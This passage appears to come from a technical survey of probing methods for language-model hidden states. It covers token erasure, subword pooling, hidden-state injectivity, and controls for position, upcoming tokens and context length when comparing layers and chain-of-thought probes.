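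GPT's final layer may not be the best place to look for a word's own properties, because the model uses that layer to predict the next token. Klafka and Ettinger found the same overall patterns one layer earlier, but middle layers could differ. The patterns also stayed similar when they added phrases such as "who was hungry" between the words, so the short distances do not explain the results.

They also trained probes to identify which of 30 nouns was the subject. Accuracy was far above chance but well below 100%, and in GPT it was highest at the "the" before the object. They suggest that models pass on general features of a word more reliably than its identity. This may be true, but the accuracies for the two kinds of information can't be compared directly, because choosing among 30 nouns is harder than choosing between singular and plural.

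### Token erasure at the end of a word

Besides containing information about other words, a hidden state can stop revealing its own token. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, 2024) found this at the last token of words and names that the tokenizer splits into several pieces. For example, Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

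Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token, each of the three tokens before it and the one after it. They used about 428,000 tokens of mixed text for training and tested the probes on names and on words from Wikipedia. At most tokens, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens through the early layers. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, accuracy for both fell sharply within those layers. They call this drop token erasure.

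A shortage of names in the probes' training data probably does not explain the drop in accuracy. Accuracy did not fall in the same way at the first and middle tokens of names, and token sequences from names were about as common in the training data as those from other text.

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for finding the units that a model treats as single words. Suppose a sequence has n tokens and ends at position q. Its erasure score is

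ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ_t Σ_i s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

where t runs over the positions in the sequence and i is −1 or −2. δ(t, i) is the drop between layer 1 and layer 9 in the probability that a probe assigns to the correct token at position t + i, using the hidden state at t. The sign s(t, i) is positive if that token lies inside the sequence and negative if it lies outside. A sequence thus scores highly if its own tokens become hard to read while the tokens before it remain readable.

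In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 recurring sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. The method found less than 2% of all multi-token words, partly because it kept only sequences that occurred more than once. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names, though others were plausible units, such as "gold medalists". Erasure is clear on average, but the score is a poor test of whether a model treats a particular sequence as one word.

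"Erasure" may also be too strong. The probes learned to read tokens from hidden states of all kinds, so their failure shows that the token can no longer be read from the usual directions. A probe trained only on hidden states at the ends of words might still recover it.

### The whole word at its last piece

As the pieces of a split word become harder to decode, the whole word becomes easier to decode. Kaplan and colleagues artificially split words and found that they could often decode the original word from the last piece's hidden state using the embedding matrix. This method doesn't work for words that the tokenizer always splits, because they have no row in the matrix. For these words, they inserted the last piece's hidden state into a new prompt that asked Llama 2-7B to repeat a word twice. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the correct word in 64% of cases. For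 22.6% of the words, it did not produce the correct word with a hidden state from any layer.

This readout is much more powerful than a top-K list because the model itself decodes the hidden state. After Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state, the model may sometimes have assembled the word from traces of its pieces. If so, the word was not yet complete at the original position.

A classifier that compares each hidden state with its nearest neighbours in the training set was also able to distinguish real words from invented ones, with 89% accuracy at the last piece in layer 13. The invented words were made by shuffling the pieces of real words while keeping typical beginnings and endings in place. For words of three or more pieces, accuracy at the second-to-last piece was only 61%. If the classifier had merely detected pieces that often occur together, accuracy there should have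 been higher.

Attention weights suggest when the model combines the pieces of a word. In two-piece words, the second piece attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and the weight then fell by up to about 90%. Single-token words attended less to the preceding token in those early layers. Together with token erasure, this suggests that the model gathers a word's pieces at its last position in the first few layers, then builds a representation of the word that makes the pieces harder to read. Patching experiments can test this account more directly.

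The result of span-restricted decoding depends on the target. At the position of "astern", the last piece of "northeastern", a search for the whole word may succeed in the same layers where a search for "astern" fails.

### First piece, last piece or average

A study that needs one vector per word has to decide what to do with words of several pieces. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, compared nine methods in mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, two multilingual models whose attention runs in both directions. They probed for grammatical features such as case, gender and verb form with a small MLP. In nearly every task, the last piece gave better results than the first. These are some of the largest differences at layer 6, along with the one task in which the first piece did better (accuracy in per cent):

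| Task | Model | First piece | Last piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case of Finnish nouns | mBERT | 33.0 | 90.7 |
| Case of Finnish nouns | XLM-RoBERTa | 49.6 | 94.4 |
| Gender of Czech adjectives | mBERT | 41.5 | 77.1 |
| Gender of German nouns | XLM-RoBERTa | 61.2 | 84.4 |
| Case of Arabic nouns | mBERT | 76.5 | 73.3 |

A researcher who probed only the first piece of each word might conclude that mBERT barely represents Finnish case. When Ács and colleagues let the probe learn how to weight the pieces, it weighted the last one most heavily in more than 80% of words.

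Part of the last piece's advantage comes from the word itself more than from the model's computation. Finnish marks case with endings, as in "talossa" ("in the house"), so the last piece often contains the answer from the start. The gap was largest in the lower layers, where probing the last piece of a Finnish noun was up to eight times as accurate as probing the first. It narrowed in higher layers, as one would expect if attention gradually spread information about the ending to the other pieces. Ács and colleagues had no data for a language that relies mainly on prefixes, where probing the first piece might work better.

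The best choice also depends on the property. For recognising names of people, places and organisations, the first piece was slightly better overall, and the choice made little difference outside the lowest layers. In Arabic, the first piece was better for case. Ács and colleagues suggest that it may carry more information about the preceding word, such as a preposition. If so, the probe was using information from that word instead of the noun's ending.

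Averaging avoids choosing a piece but can dilute the signal. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) compared averaging with using the last token in two multilingual models. Using the last token gave higher accuracy in both, with 82.6% versus 75.3% in mT5 and 82.9% versus 76.4% in ByT5. ByT5 processes text byte by byte, so its input is close to the single characters in Yang and colleagues' study.

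There is a stronger reason to prefer the last piece in a generative model. At "Space", the model has not yet processed the token that distinguishes "Space Needle" from "Space Station". Averaging would mix this incomplete state with the last piece's state, from which the whole word can be read. However, the last position is a poor choice for probing which pieces make up the word, because of token erasure.

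Researchers can also choose which piece of a word to probe by comparing results, provided they do not use the test set to choose. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) compared the first and last pieces on separate development data for each task and chose the last in 98% of cases. This method finds the piece from which the property is easiest to read, but it does not show that the information came from that word, because the last piece can also carry information from the neighbouring words.

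### What a hidden state contains in principle

Probing results suggest that some positions contain information that others lack. In theory, however, almost any hidden state in a generative model is enough to identify all the text up to that point. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different inputs almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. If r(s; θ) is the final hidden state at the last token of text s in a model with weights θ, then with probability 1

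s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all texts up to the model's maximum length. A map with this property is called injective, or one-to-one. The proof has three steps:

1. For two different texts, the squared distance between their final hidden states is a smooth function of the weights, of a type called real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so thin that it has no volume.
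2. The distance is not zero everywhere, because it is possible to construct weights that separate the two texts. For example, an attention head can copy the first token that differs between them to the last position. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both texts the same hidden state.
3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it cannot squeeze a region with volume into one of these thin sets. The result thus still holds after any finite number of training steps.

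The theorem assumes smooth components and random starting weights. For instance, it fails if someone deliberately gives two vocabulary items the same input vector. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of texts in six models and found no pair with the same hidden state.

They then used the result to reconstruct text. Their algorithm needs the model and the hidden states at every position of one layer. It tries possible first tokens until one produces the observed hidden state, then keeps that token and moves on to the second. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. They conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing.

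Recovering text from a single hidden state is much harder. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained small language models on web text, froze them, and trained a second network to reconstruct 512-token inputs from the last token's final hidden state. The second network got 5.0% of tokens right with a trained transformer and 4.7% with an untrained one. It got 33.5% right when the first model had instead been trained to compress its input for later reconstruction, so the method could extract far more when the information was in a suitable form.

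Badger's result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the hidden states differ but not that the difference is large or easy to interpret. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no two inputs with the same hidden state, but reports that the separation between hidden states can shrink considerably with longer texts or when the model stores its numbers at very low precision.

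The theory also sets an upper limit on what a hidden state can contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* measures the information that a representation R provides about a label T by how much it reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before one knows R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The model computes R from the text S, and processing cannot add information, so

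I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If no two texts share a representation, the text can in principle be recovered from R, and the two sides are equal. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* assumed that every hidden state in BERT is unique and concluded that BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem supports a similar conclusion for generative models, though it does not cover BERT.

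This holds even for facts that the text does not state. Brauer and colleagues found tungsten's atomic number in the hidden states for a question that mentions tungsten but does not give the number. In the formula's sense, the word "tungsten" already provides all the information about the number, because the number depends only on the element. An ideal probe could learn the periodic table and give the right answer from the word alone. The model's contribution is to put the number in a form that a simple readout can find.

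An ideal probe would therefore be useless for localisation, because it would decode "natural" with equal accuracy from the hidden state at the "l" of "natural", the "s" of "gas" or the question mark. The paper suggests that probing research should focus on how easy information is to extract. Voita and Titov's description length is one way to measure this.

Saying that information is located at a position can only mean that it is easy to read there with a particular readout. Yang and colleagues' readout finds a word at the positions of its own letters, but a stronger readout might also find it at many later positions, and both results would be correct.

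## Controls for position and for the text about to be written

A probe that reads the right position can still succeed without decoding the property the researcher wants. A hidden state also reflects how far into the text it comes and which word the model is about to write, and the probe may use either of these instead. This matters especially in studies of chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, because that reasoning changes from beginning to end and often names several possible answers.

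### Position as a shortcut

Suppose a property holds for 40% of the hidden states in the first half of a text and 10% of those in the second half. A probe that detects only which half a state comes from would reach an AUROC of 0.70 without using anything about the text's content. AUROC, a common measure for such probes, is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen state with the property than to one without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

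*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* describes two controls for position and upcoming text. The researchers gave LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions from 25 reasoning tasks, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once for the answer alone. They took the hidden state at each token of the reasoning and inserted it at the last token of the answer-only prompt. If the model then answered correctly, they labelled the state "recovering", and otherwise "failed". On average, 17% of states were recovering in LLaMA and 28% in Qwen. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden state and tested it on questions it had not seen.

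Earlier states were recovering more often than later ones, so the probe could have inferred a state's position and predicted the usual outcome there. The two controls replace the labels in different ways:

- **Origin control.** Every state at a given position gets the same random label, such as "recovering" for all states at the 40th token of the reasoning. A probe can predict these labels only by working out where a state comes from.
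- **Within-position control.** The real labels are shuffled among the states at the same position. If 20% of states at the 40th token were recovering, 20% still are, but which ones is now random. A probe can do better than guessing only by learning how often states at each position recover.

In the invented example, the within-position control would also score about 0.70, because shuffling leaves the rates of 40% and 10% unchanged. A real probe that scored 0.70 would then have a selectivity of zero.

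These are the average AUROCs over the 25 tasks and the resulting selectivities:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The score on the within-position control is barely above chance, so position explains little of the probe's success. The score on the origin control is higher because a probe that recognised every position exactly would get every label right. On the within-position control, the same probe could beat chance only to the extent that label rates differ between positions.

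Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, but it varied widely. For Qwen, it was 0.401 on a task about geometric shapes and only 0.042 on one about judging causes, where the real probe scored 0.524. The remaining signal also transferred between tasks to some extent. Probes trained on one task and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.663 for LLaMA and 0.630 for Qwen, compared with 0.518 and 0.507 for the within-position control.

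A probe could pass the within-position control by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, even if it could not distinguish a useful state from a useless one in the same chain of reasoning. Each question has only one chain, and therefore only one state at each position, so any two states at the same position come from different questions. Shuffling the labels within each chain would show how much of the score comes from differences between questions. The controls also count position from the start of the chain, and chains differ in length, so a probe could still use signs that the reasoning is nearly finished.

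### Simpler checks on position

A researcher can also train a classifier that receives only the position. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of whether hidden states reveal what a model is doing at each point in its reasoning. The study distinguished eight operations, such as extracting facts from the question, recalling a formula and doing arithmetic. Some of these have a typical position, since a model usually extracts facts near the beginning and states its answer at the end.

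The average AUROCs were:

| Model | Position only | Text only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Position alone is informative, but the text-only classifier, which uses word counts, is a much stronger baseline. In Qwen3-8B, the hidden states improve on the text-only classifier by 0.088 and on position by 0.219. Jeong and colleagues also divided the reasoning into five intervals and tested the original probes within each one, where position varies much less. AUROC stayed between 0.916 and 0.973, so most of the signal remains under this control.

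Another check is to probe for the same information at a different token. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) describes probes for two facts about a number sequence, one expected at the 27th token and one at the 57th. As a control, a probe for each fact is also trained at the other token. The two comparisons are not equally demanding, because tokens in this model can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Information at the 27th token can be copied to the 57th, but the later number can be decoded from the 27th only if the sequence up to that point makes it predictable. Failing to decode the later number from the earlier token is therefore weak evidence that the number is localised.

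### Finding the step where reasoning fails

Position baselines are especially important when a probe must find a place in the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes can find the step at which a model's reasoning goes irreversibly wrong. It used hard mathematics problems and two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

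They divided each chain of reasoning into steps of at least 400 tokens. To find out whether the model could still recover after a given step, they made it continue from there several times, usually 8 or 16, and recorded how often it reached the correct answer. If V_t is this success rate after step t, the failing step is

t_fail = min { t : max over t′ ≥ t of V_t′ ≤ 0.1 }

The failing step is the first step after which the success rate never rises above 10%. The definition depends on later steps because a model can make an error, detect it and return to a promising approach. Subhnil and colleagues excluded problems that the model could hardly ever solve from the start and chains that remained recoverable to the end, since neither has a failing step partway through.

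Failing steps tend to come late. In the chains of the smaller model, the median was 70% of the way through, and in those of the larger one 75%. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that knows only the number of steps, L:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

They chose the fraction f using other problems. With f = 0.75, for example, the rule would pick step 15 in a 21-step chain.

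Their main probe for the 4-billion-parameter model read the hidden states of the whole chain and was trained with the failing steps as labels. On 2,289 chains from unseen problems, it came within two steps of the failing step 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. They trained the probe ten times, varying the random seed and one training setting, and it never beat the rule. For the larger model, they tested only a probe that predicts success rates, which scored 42.9% against 50.3% for the rule.

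A little information may remain after the control. In every run, only one of the two methods, the probe or the rule, found the failing step in 32% to 37% of chains, so the probe was not just reproducing the rule. Averaging the predictions of five probes improved on the rule by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.0. With the other training setting, the improvement was 1.7 points and the interval included zero.

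Matching steps by position had a similar effect on another finding. Subhnil and colleagues also used a probe to estimate, after each step, the probability that the final answer would be correct. In the larger model, the estimate was on average 0.035 lower at the failing step than at other steps of the same chain. Compared only with steps at a similar depth, it was 0.005 lower. In the smaller model, the difference shrank from 0.021 to 0.002, which was indistinguishable from zero. So most of the apparent drop at the failing step was a general difference between early and late steps.

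These results do not show that the hidden states lack the information. Eight or 16 continuations give only a rough success rate, so in many chains the labelled failing step may be off by a few steps. Subhnil and colleagues' stored positions also did not account for the filler tokens that a program adds to shorter texts to make them equally long when it processes several at once. The probes therefore read up to 512 tokens too early, and in about half of the chains the hidden state meant to represent the last step came from an earlier one. The team did not repeat the tests with corrected positions. They suspect that the rough labels matter more, but either problem could have hidden a real signal.

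### The next word as a shortcut

Several studies have trained probes to predict a model's final answer while it is still reasoning. These probes can succeed early even if the model hasn't decided, because models often mention possible answers as they reason. Just before a model writes "Anna", its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that name. If Anna is also the final answer, a probe can predict it by detecting the word the model is about to write.

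Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, designed a test that separates these two explanations, which they call emission-controlled probing. Its main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles with several candidate answers, all presented in the same way. The test has four steps:

1. Take puzzles that the model solved correctly, and find the first place where it mentions a wrong candidate before it has named the right one.
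2. Read the hidden state at the token just before that mention. Train one probe to identify the candidate about to be mentioned, M, and another of the same design to identify the final answer, F.
3. Compare each probe with its own chance level. With K candidates, guessing gives 1/K for F. M is never the correct answer, so a probe that had learned only to rule out the correct answer would score 1/(K − 1).
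4. Subtract the two improvements over chance, averaging the chance levels over all puzzles:

gap = [accuracy(M) − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy(F) − 1/K]

The probes were small, compressing the hidden state and each candidate's vector to four numbers before comparing them. Before fitting any probe, Han and colleagues set the conditions for concluding that the hidden state reveals the next mention rather than the answer. The accuracy for M had to be at least 15 points above chance and statistically clear, the accuracy for F had to stay below a set threshold, and the gap between the two accuracies had to be at least 10 points. They also required at least 150 examples. They recorded these rules internally but did not publish the record, so outsiders can't check when the rules were set.

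The results, in per cent with chance levels in brackets, were:

| Model and task | Next mention | Final answer | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6 (23.4) | 22.1 (18.6) | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7 (24.4) | 24.0 (19.2) | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 70.5 (21.1) | 16.6 (17.3) | 51.1 |

The evidence from Logical Deduction, a public set of puzzles about the order of objects, is weaker. Only 61 examples met the original conditions, so Han and colleagues used a larger set that includes mentions after the model had named the answer.

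They also measured how accurately the final answer could be decoded around the point where Qwen3.5-4B first wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. Probing only the token just before the answer would give a high score but little evidence of when the model reached its decision.

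Very little of the final-answer signal survives in these puzzles. To test whether the probe could detect a weak signal, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's vector to the hidden states at different strengths and retrained the probe. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy for F rose from 22.1% with nothing added to 24.9% at a thirtieth of full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 97.5% at full strength. If the model stores the answer in the same form as the added vector, its own signal is weaker than the one added at a thirtieth. The model may well use another form, which this test could miss.

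The small excess over chance might also be real. Including all first mentions of a wrong candidate, even those after the correct one, gave an accuracy for F of 23.2% against a chance level of 18.7%. This excess of 4.5 points is close to the original 3.5, but with 883 examples instead of 353 it was large enough to cross the threshold. The extra examples could contain traces of the answer the model had already written, so this result does not establish whether there was an earlier signal.

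### When the final answer is easier to decode

Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a second experiment, for which they also set the rules in advance. Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. F was the letter of the model's final answer, and M was the next option letter it mentioned within 64 tokens of a given position in its reasoning. They kept all positions where F and M differed.

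For 467 questions at layer 22, the final-answer probe was 62.8 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the most common letter, while the probe for the next mention was only 23.0 points better. At layer 31, the margins were 57.6 and 17.3 points.

The next word cannot explain this final-answer signal, because the next option letter mentioned was never the final answer. The probe was still 40.2 points above the baseline at positions before any option letter had been mentioned, so earlier text does not fully explain the signal either. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

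However, this probe used attention to combine all the hidden states from the start of the reasoning up to the position being tested. Its success shows that the answer can be decoded from somewhere in that stretch, not that it can be decoded at a particular token. The sizes of the two scores are also hard to compare, because F stays the same throughout a chain while M keeps changing and may be harder to learn.

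Han and colleagues do not know which difference reverses the result, since the model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed. The model is probably not the whole explanation. In a less strictly controlled follow-up, Qwen3.5-4B, which had shown the original pattern on DecisionDepth, also gave the stronger final-answer signal on MMLU at layer 19. They also tried the new probe on DecisionDepth, but it did not learn M reliably. They reported no accuracies for it because that failure does not show that the information is missing.

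The experiments suggest that when a probe decodes an answer just before a model mentions a candidate, the researcher needs to show that the probe can still decode that answer when the next candidate is a different one. The final-answer signal passed this test on MMLU but largely failed it on DecisionDepth.

### Text the model has already written

A hidden state late in the reasoning can contain information that attention has copied from anything the model has written so far. *Why2Speak* (2026) notes that a probe at the end of the reasoning may pick up the model's stated explanation. If it does, agreement between the probe and the explanation does not show that the model had this reason before it began to write.

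One remedy is to probe hidden states from before the model states its answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) took hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, and used a filter to exclude responses that had already stated an answer. A probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Only 45 of the 412 test responses were incorrect, and 15 of the 412 had already stated an answer in a format that the filter missed.

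A probe that reads hidden states early still needs a text baseline. In the same study, surface features did about as well as the hidden states at comparing different questions, although the hidden states helped to distinguish between two responses to the same question. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models write their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text can match or beat probes on the hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues' probe for correct answers reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier using eleven text features.

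Another solution is to design a task in which the visible answer doesn't reveal whether it is correct. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* uses a task in which an ant follows a series of moves on a grid. The model sees a proposed final position, which is either correct or taken from another example, so a classifier that uses only the proposed position scores exactly 0.5. A probe scored 0.70 on short paths and 0.58 on paths too long for the model to follow without writing anything down. The signal on short paths therefore can't have come from the wording of the answer.

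### Reading at the word and at the answer

A model may represent a property of a word whether or not anyone asks about it, or it may work out the property only in response to a question. A probe at the end of the question cannot distinguish these cases. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) compared probes at two positions in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The probes predicted properties such as a word's last letter.

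In the question prompt, "The last letter of the word 'cat' is", the hidden state was read at the final token, where the model is about to answer. In the neutral comparison sentence, "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", the hidden states were read at the tokens of "cat". At that point the model has seen only the opening words and "cat" itself, so no question can have influenced those hidden states.

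No word appeared in both the training and test sets. Acharya and colleagues also calculated a word-only floor, the best accuracy they could get from simple facts such as the word's length and which letters it contains. This floor can be high. Because English words tend to end in certain letters, the length and set of letters are enough to guess the last letter more than half the time.

The table shows the floor and how many percentage points above it the probes scored, averaged over the 16 models. For reads at the word, it shows the better result from using either the last token or the average of all the word's tokens.

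| Property | Floor (%) | At the word, neutral sentence | End of neutral sentence | Answer position, with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 45.7 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 53.7 |
| Last letter | 54.7 | 31.4 | 11.5 | 35.6 |
| Most frequent letter | 44.2 | 16.5 | 8.4 | 28.3 |
| Word length | 36.3 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 19.3 |

A probe can decode a word's last letter almost as well from the word in a neutral sentence as from the answer position, so decoding it at the answer position is poor evidence that the model computed it in response to the question. By contrast, a linear probe for word length scores barely above the floor at the word but clearly succeeds once the model has processed the question.

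Small and large models differ in a way the averages don't show. In Qwen3-0.6B, the last letter was easier to decode at the word (30.7 points above the floor) than at the answer position (25.7). The reverse was true in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, with 34.4 points at the word and 43.4 at the answer position. Larger models therefore do more than pass on what a linear probe can find at the word. They may combine information from several tokens, compute something new or put existing information into a form that is easier to decode.

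The next token could also explain part of the advantage of the answer position, because the last letter is both what the probe must predict there and what the model should write next. To see how much depended on the exact question, Acharya and colleagues asked about a different property of the same word, such as its length, and again probed for the last letter. About 70% of the improvement over the neutral sentence appeared only when the prompt asked for the last letter. This result is consistent with the probe reading the upcoming answer, but also with the model retrieving the letter only when it needs it. Probing at the word avoids the problem, since the next token in the neutral sentence is a quotation mark.

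Using the word-only floor as the baseline changed some conclusions. With three examples in the prompt, removing the question appeared to leave half of the last-letter signal at the final token when the baseline was always guessing the most common letter, but none of it when the baseline was the word-only floor.

Small differences between prompts also need a control. Acharya and colleagues found that placing a question before the word made its last letter easier to decode at the word in all 16 models, by 6.2 points on average. Changing "The word" to "In the word", without adding a question, accounted for 4.1 points of this increase. The question itself added 2.1 points, with an increase in only 11 of the 16 models. They concluded that they had no reliable evidence that the models had prepared for the question.

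Their split separates words but not tokens, a weakness it shares with Datta and colleagues' main test on letter counts. About 73% of the last-letter signal at the word was already present in the input embeddings, so some of it may come from recognising tokens rather than from a general representation of spelling.

Acharya and colleagues also made a padding error, which they corrected before reporting their results. Their original program located the answer position as if the filler tokens came after the text, but Gemma-2's tokenizer puts them before it, so the program read the wrong token. As a result, Gemma-2-9B appeared to name a word's first letter correctly only 9.8% of the time. When they ran the prompts one at a time and let the model generate text freely, it was correct every time.

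## Comparing layers

After choosing which token to read, researchers must choose a layer, and most try all of them. They apply a readout at each layer, score it on the same test examples, and plot the scores against depth. People use this curve to make three kinds of claim: that information first appears where the score rises above chance, that it is strongest where the curve peaks, and that it fades where the curve falls.

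The layer where information "first appears" depends on how sensitive the readout is and on how far above chance a score must be to count. When many layers have nearly equal scores, one may be highest only by chance, since sampling error alone is about 1.9 points either way with 1,000 test examples and 90% accuracy. A falling curve shows that the readout has stopped working, but the information may still be there in another form, as with token erasure.

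### Expected layer and centre of gravity

Comparing whole curves for many tasks is awkward, so researchers often reduce each one to a single number. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) used two such numbers. For the expected layer, the researcher trains a series of probes, where probe P(ℓ) can use every layer from 0 up to ℓ. The gain from adding layer ℓ is

Δ(ℓ) = Score(P(ℓ)) − Score(P(ℓ−1))

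and the expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

The centre of gravity comes from a single probe that reads a mixture of all the layers. During training it learns a weight s(ℓ) for each layer, and the weights add up to 1:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ s(ℓ)

Here is an invented example for a model with four layers above its input vectors, with scores in per cent:

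| Layer | This layer alone | All layers up to this one | Gain | Mixing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | – | 0.1 |
| 1 | 72 | 75 | 15 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 83 | 85 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 88 | 89 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 84 | 90 | 1 | 0.2 |

The expected layer is (15 + 20 + 12 + 4)/30 = 1.7, the centre of gravity is 2.5, and the best single layer is layer 3. The expected layer is low because most of the improvement comes from the early layers. The centre of gravity is higher because the mixing probe gives layer 3 a large weight. The property is easiest to read there, even though layer 3 adds little to the layers below it.

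Both measures can be misleading. The expected layer does not reflect the size of the total gain, and it is unreliable when that gain is small. If the cumulative scores were 60.0, 60.5, 60.1, 60.1 and 60.1, the expected layer would be (0.5 − 0.8)/0.1 = −3, which is not a valid layer. The centre of gravity depends on the length of the hidden-state vectors. Suppose the hidden states at layer 4 in the table are twice as long as those at the other layers. Rescaling them to equal length would double the weight that layer 4 needs to produce the same mixture, and the centre of gravity would move from 2.5 to 2.75 even though the probe's input had not changed.

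### Distance between words as a confound

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* concluded that BERT processes language in the same order as a traditional text-processing system, with parts of speech in the lower layers, then syntax, then meaning. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the measurements but disputed this interpretation. Tasks also differ in context length, which is how much text a prediction has to span. For a named entity, this is the length of the name, while for a grammatical relation it is the distance between the two words, which may be most of a sentence. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, a task with long distances will look like a high-level task regardless of the kind of linguistic information it tests.

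One study tested seven tasks on the 12-layer version of BERT and computed the expected layer separately for examples of similar context length. For grammatical relations, semantic roles, coreference and classifying relations between nouns, the expected layer rose as the study included examples with longer contexts.

Slobodkin and colleagues' most striking comparison was between grammatical relations and entity names. Within every range of context lengths, relations had the lower expected layer, but relations spanning nine or more tokens had a higher expected layer than names spanning three to five. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox. In a simplified example with invented numbers, relations have an expected layer of 3 at short distances and 6 at long ones, while names have 4 and 7. If 80% of the relations are long and 90% of the names are short, the weighted averages are 5.4 for relations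 and 4.3 for names, so relations have the higher average despite being lower at both distances.

One remedy is to give both tasks the same distribution of context lengths. Slobodkin and colleagues did this with a quantity from causal analysis called the natural direct effect. For tasks t₁ and t₂ it is

NDE = Σ_c [E(c, t₂) − E(c, t₁)] × P(c | t₁)

where E(c, t) is the expected layer of task t at context length c, and P(c | t₁) is the share of t₁'s examples that have this length. For one pair of tasks, the difference in expected layer became more than 50 times as large, a change of 1.24 layers. For another it shrank by 86%, or 0.73 layers. The fiftyfold figure sounds more dramatic than it is, because the two tasks had started out less than 0.03 layers apart. The second result matters more, since it removed most of a gap of about 0.85 layers. For some pairs the order reversed.

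They also plotted the expected layer for each length range separately, which avoids having to choose a distribution. By allowing each task any mix of lengths, they could obtain 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks, or about 4%, so the order is much less certain than the pipeline account suggests, but it is not arbitrary.

Slobodkin and colleagues trained each probe on examples of all lengths and sorted only the test examples by length. A probe trained on few long examples might do worse on them, so some of the effect of length could come from the probe's training. Retraining the probe for each length range would separate the effect of training from that of length, but it would take much more computation.

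In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) suggest that layer depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works. Their probe, GridLoc, takes into account token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layer depth. With it they found regularities stronger than those tied to depth.

### The word-recovery curves

In Yang and colleagues' study of character-level input, each model's recovery curves look much the same on all four sets of questions, but the curves differ considerably between models. In Gemma-2-9B, most words become decodable in the early layers, and the curve stays high through the last layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of the canonical tokens become decodable in the early layers, and most of the others become decodable during a sharp second rise in the middle-to-late layers.

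Both shapes remain under the span restriction, but the test with different values of K supports only Gemma's early plateau. Checking whether Llama's second stage remains at K = 1 would be useful, because a word that only ever ranks fourth or fifth could enter the lists through a small change in the hidden states.

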